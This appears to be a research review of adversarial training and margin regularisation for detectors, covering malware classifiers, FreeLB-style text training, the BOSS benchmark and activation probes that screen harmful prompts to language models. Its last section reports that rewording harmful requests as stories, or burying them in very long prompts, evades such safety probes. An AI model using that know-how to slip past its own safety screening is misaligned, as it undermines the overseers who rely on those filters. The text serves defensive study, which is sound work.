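Two of the seven detectors are linear. One is an ordinary support vector machine, and the other is SecSVM, a variant that limits the size of each feature's weight. This limit is a form of margin regularisation against attackers who change a few features. If an app scores 2 and no weight is larger than 0.25, an attacker must change at least eight features to evade detection.

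Without adversarial training, the limit was almost useless. When the attacker practised on a similar detector, the learned attack succeeded 99.1% of the time against the ordinary SVM and 98.2% against SecSVM. The results with adversarial training depend on the attack used in training:

| Training attack | Success against SVM | Success against SecSVM | First-month F1, SVM | First-month F1, SecSVM |
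|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 99.9% | 48.4% | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| Learned | 9.8% | 8.9% | 73.7 | 60.8 |

The limit halved the learned attack's success when adversarial training was weak, but made no clear difference when it was strong. SecSVM had a much lower F1 in the first month, but over three years, SecSVM with the stronger adversarial training had an F1 of 32.2, compared with 25.0 for the SVM. This compares two whole detectors, so it is weaker evidence than a test that adds one term to an otherwise identical model.

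### Windows malware and feature-space attacks

A margin in feature space might still be useful if it made realistic evasion harder. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested something close to this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* Their detector converts Windows programs into images and classifies them with a neural network. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024, updated it each month from July with 500 labelled programs, and tested it on programs from the following month, ending in December. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in each test month had not appeared the month before.

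One malware study used two kinds of adversarial training. The first trained the classifier on PGD attacks, which change pixel values in an image of a program and may produce an image that no working program matches. The second trained it on real programs, modified so that they still worked. Without a defence, PGD attacks always succeeded and the modified programs succeeded 13% of the time. Each kind of training worked against its own attack, reducing the success rate to as little as 3.2% for PGD and to about 5% for modified programs.

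Detectors trained on modified programs still failed every time under PGD. PGD training gave no consistent protection against modified programs, and a larger epsilon did not reliably help. At false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%, nearly all the PGD-trained detectors were at least as easy to evade with modified programs as the undefended one. The test sets were small, from 54 to 541 programs, but the result is a reason not to judge a malware detector by its margin in feature space.

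The drawbacks also depended on which programs the defender modified. Modifying only the recent programs reduced detection of ordinary malware by at most 4 points. Modifying the older training programs as well lowered attack success only from about 5% to 3%. It also reduced detection by 32 to 44 points, and training took about 77 times as long as for the undefended detector.

For the older programs, Li, Akil and Bertino chose the PGD changes either to raise the classification loss or, as in TRADES, to change the predicted probabilities as much as possible. Raising the classification loss gave more robustness to PGD, while the TRADES-like attack usually preserved slightly more ordinary detection. The comparison changes only how the attack inputs are chosen, so it does not show the effect of a smoothness penalty on its own.

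To test this properly, researchers would train the same detector with and without a margin term that counts realistic modifications, then have an attacker who adapts after each update try to evade both versions with later malware. Neither malware study did this.

### Adversarial training on word embeddings

Replacing words is a discrete choice, so an attacker cannot simply follow a gradient from one word to the next. A common shortcut in training is to change the embeddings instead, which can move by any amount. *FreeLB* (2019) does this when adapting a pretrained language model to a task:

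1. Add a small random change δ to the embeddings of a batch of texts.
2. Compute the loss, and its gradients with respect to both the weights and δ.
3. Store the gradient for the weights. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, and bring it back within the size limit if necessary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the weights once using the average of the stored gradients.

FreeLB uses the gradients from every attack step, whereas standard PGD training uses only those from the last. It was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, and the paper explicitly excludes security from its aims. The paper notes that adversarial training often raises the clean accuracy of language models, unlike that of image classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that FreeLB searches only a narrow region around each text. A later version,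 FreeLB++, uses a larger region and more steps.

SMART, another fine-tuning method from 2019, adds a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is essentially the TRADES penalty applied to embeddings, with the KL divergence taken in both directions. SMART also limits how far each update can change the model's predictions, so a gain from the full method may not come from the penalty.

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) compares adversarial training (FreeLB) with a smoothness term (a KL consistency penalty) in a competition on logical reasoning. The system with FreeLB and the one with the penalty both scored 57.53. However, they also differed in one other loss term, and the score did not measure resistance to attack. The team kept the penalty for its larger model because FreeLB took more computation.

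### The BOSS benchmark for shifted text

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built a benchmark called BOSS because earlier tests of shifted text were often too easy. For example, researchers often trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another very similar one. BOSS has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets that differ from it in source and meaning and cause large drops in performance. For the classification tasks, the results in per cent were:

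| Task and training data | Shifted test data | Ordinary training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon reviews) | DynaSent, adversarially written sentences | 47.38 | 47.94 |
| | SemEval, tweets | 49.90 | 47.88 |
| | SST, film reviews | 75.16 | 76.66 |
| Toxicity (online comments) | AdvCivil, attacked comments | 57.47 | 63.55 |
| | Implicit Hate, tweets | 63.77 | 62.22 |
| | ToxiGen, machine-written text | 68.83 | 67.98 |
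| Inference (MNLI) | ANLI, adversarially written pairs | 36.19 | 36.13 |
| | ContractNLI, contracts | 37.06 | 40.94 |
| | WANLI, machine-written pairs | 63.32 | 63.58 |

Across all tasks, including name recognition and question answering, FreeLB improved results on nine of the 15 shifted datasets and lowered them on six, with an average gain of 0.9 points. Yuan and colleagues tested four other methods and concluded that none of the five improved significantly on ordinary training, though FreeLB was the most effective. Label smoothing lowered the average by about 0.2 points.

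The largest gain was on AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by attacking comments like those in the training data. AdvCivil is the toxicity dataset that most resembles an attack, so the result fits the image tests, where adversarial training helped most on shifts similar to attacks. The size of the gain is uncertain because the ordinary model's AdvCivil accuracy is 57.47% in the table above but 50.67% elsewhere in the preprint. The 57.47% may be a copying error, since it and the ordinary model's other toxicity results are identical to those for a data-augmentation method.

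Using a larger model improved accuracy more than FreeLB did. On the nine shifted classification datasets, ordinary training of a three-billion-parameter model raised average accuracy by about 3.0 points, compared with 0.9 for FreeLB on the smaller model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general language model from 2023, scored 77.18% on DynaSent with a few examples in its prompt, about 29 points above FreeLB.

BOSS does not test whether robustness to attack persists on shifted text, and it includes no method that directly enlarges margins. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tests attacks made of real text on classifiers for spam and harmful requests. Adversarial training made models of every size more robust, and the gain carried over to the same attack with twice as many search steps. When training used random text instead, the benefit against the stronger attack was greater for smaller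 models. A longer search is a milder test than a new kind of attack or a new source of text.

### Classifiers that screen prompts and outputs

Companies use classifiers to detect harmful requests to language models and attempts to hijack them with hidden instructions. Many are probes, small classifiers that take the language model's internal activations as input. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The study compared ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with a stricter test on a dataset left out of training.

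AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 for one model in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. Across four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Performance on a particular dataset was also unpredictable. Probes using one model's activations caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on software agents, while probes using another model's activations caught none.

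Fomin tried seven remedies, and none came close to removing the drop. One was called adversarial training, but it trains a network's features to carry no information about which dataset a prompt came from, so the result is not evidence about whether training on attacked inputs would help.

Other studies differ on how badly such probes transfer. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% on familiar data and drops of 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that its probes transferred relatively well, and attributes many of the apparent false alarms to datasets that define "harmful" differently. Part of the measured loss may therefore be disagreement about labels, which margin regularisation cannot fix. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, recovered some performance by adding a short instruction asking the language model to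 classify the prompt, which raised average AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) separate distribution shift from attack most clearly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each classifier missed. A language model had disguised the rewritten requests as part of a story.

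| Classifier | Short requests | Very long prompts | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 43.39 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 35.50 |
| Redesigned probe, trained on short prompts | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58 | 6.06 | 20.65 |

Better design or more varied training data nearly solved the problem of long prompts, but the probes still missed more than a third of the rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

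Text classifiers can also fail under shift. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a multilingual safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the competition's shifted test data. The team reached 0.66 by checking separately whether the request was harmful and whether the model had refused it. Shift can also come from the defender's own software. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns that small updates to an embedding model can silently break a toxicity classifier built on its embeddings.

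Developers do use adversarial training for these classifiers. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a prompt classifier trained on disguised prompts that have fooled it, together with the originals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual prompt classifier, discusses training on pairs of texts that differ by a minimal edit. This approach is closer to margin training over real texts, since it gives the classifier examples near the decision boundary.

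None of these studies separates the effects of adversarial training and a margin term on unfamiliar topics or languages. To do that, researchers would need to train four versions of the same classifier, with neither method, with each alone and with both, while leaving whole topics and languages out of training. They could then test each version on the omitted material, first as written and then after an adaptive attacker had reworded it without changing its meaning.
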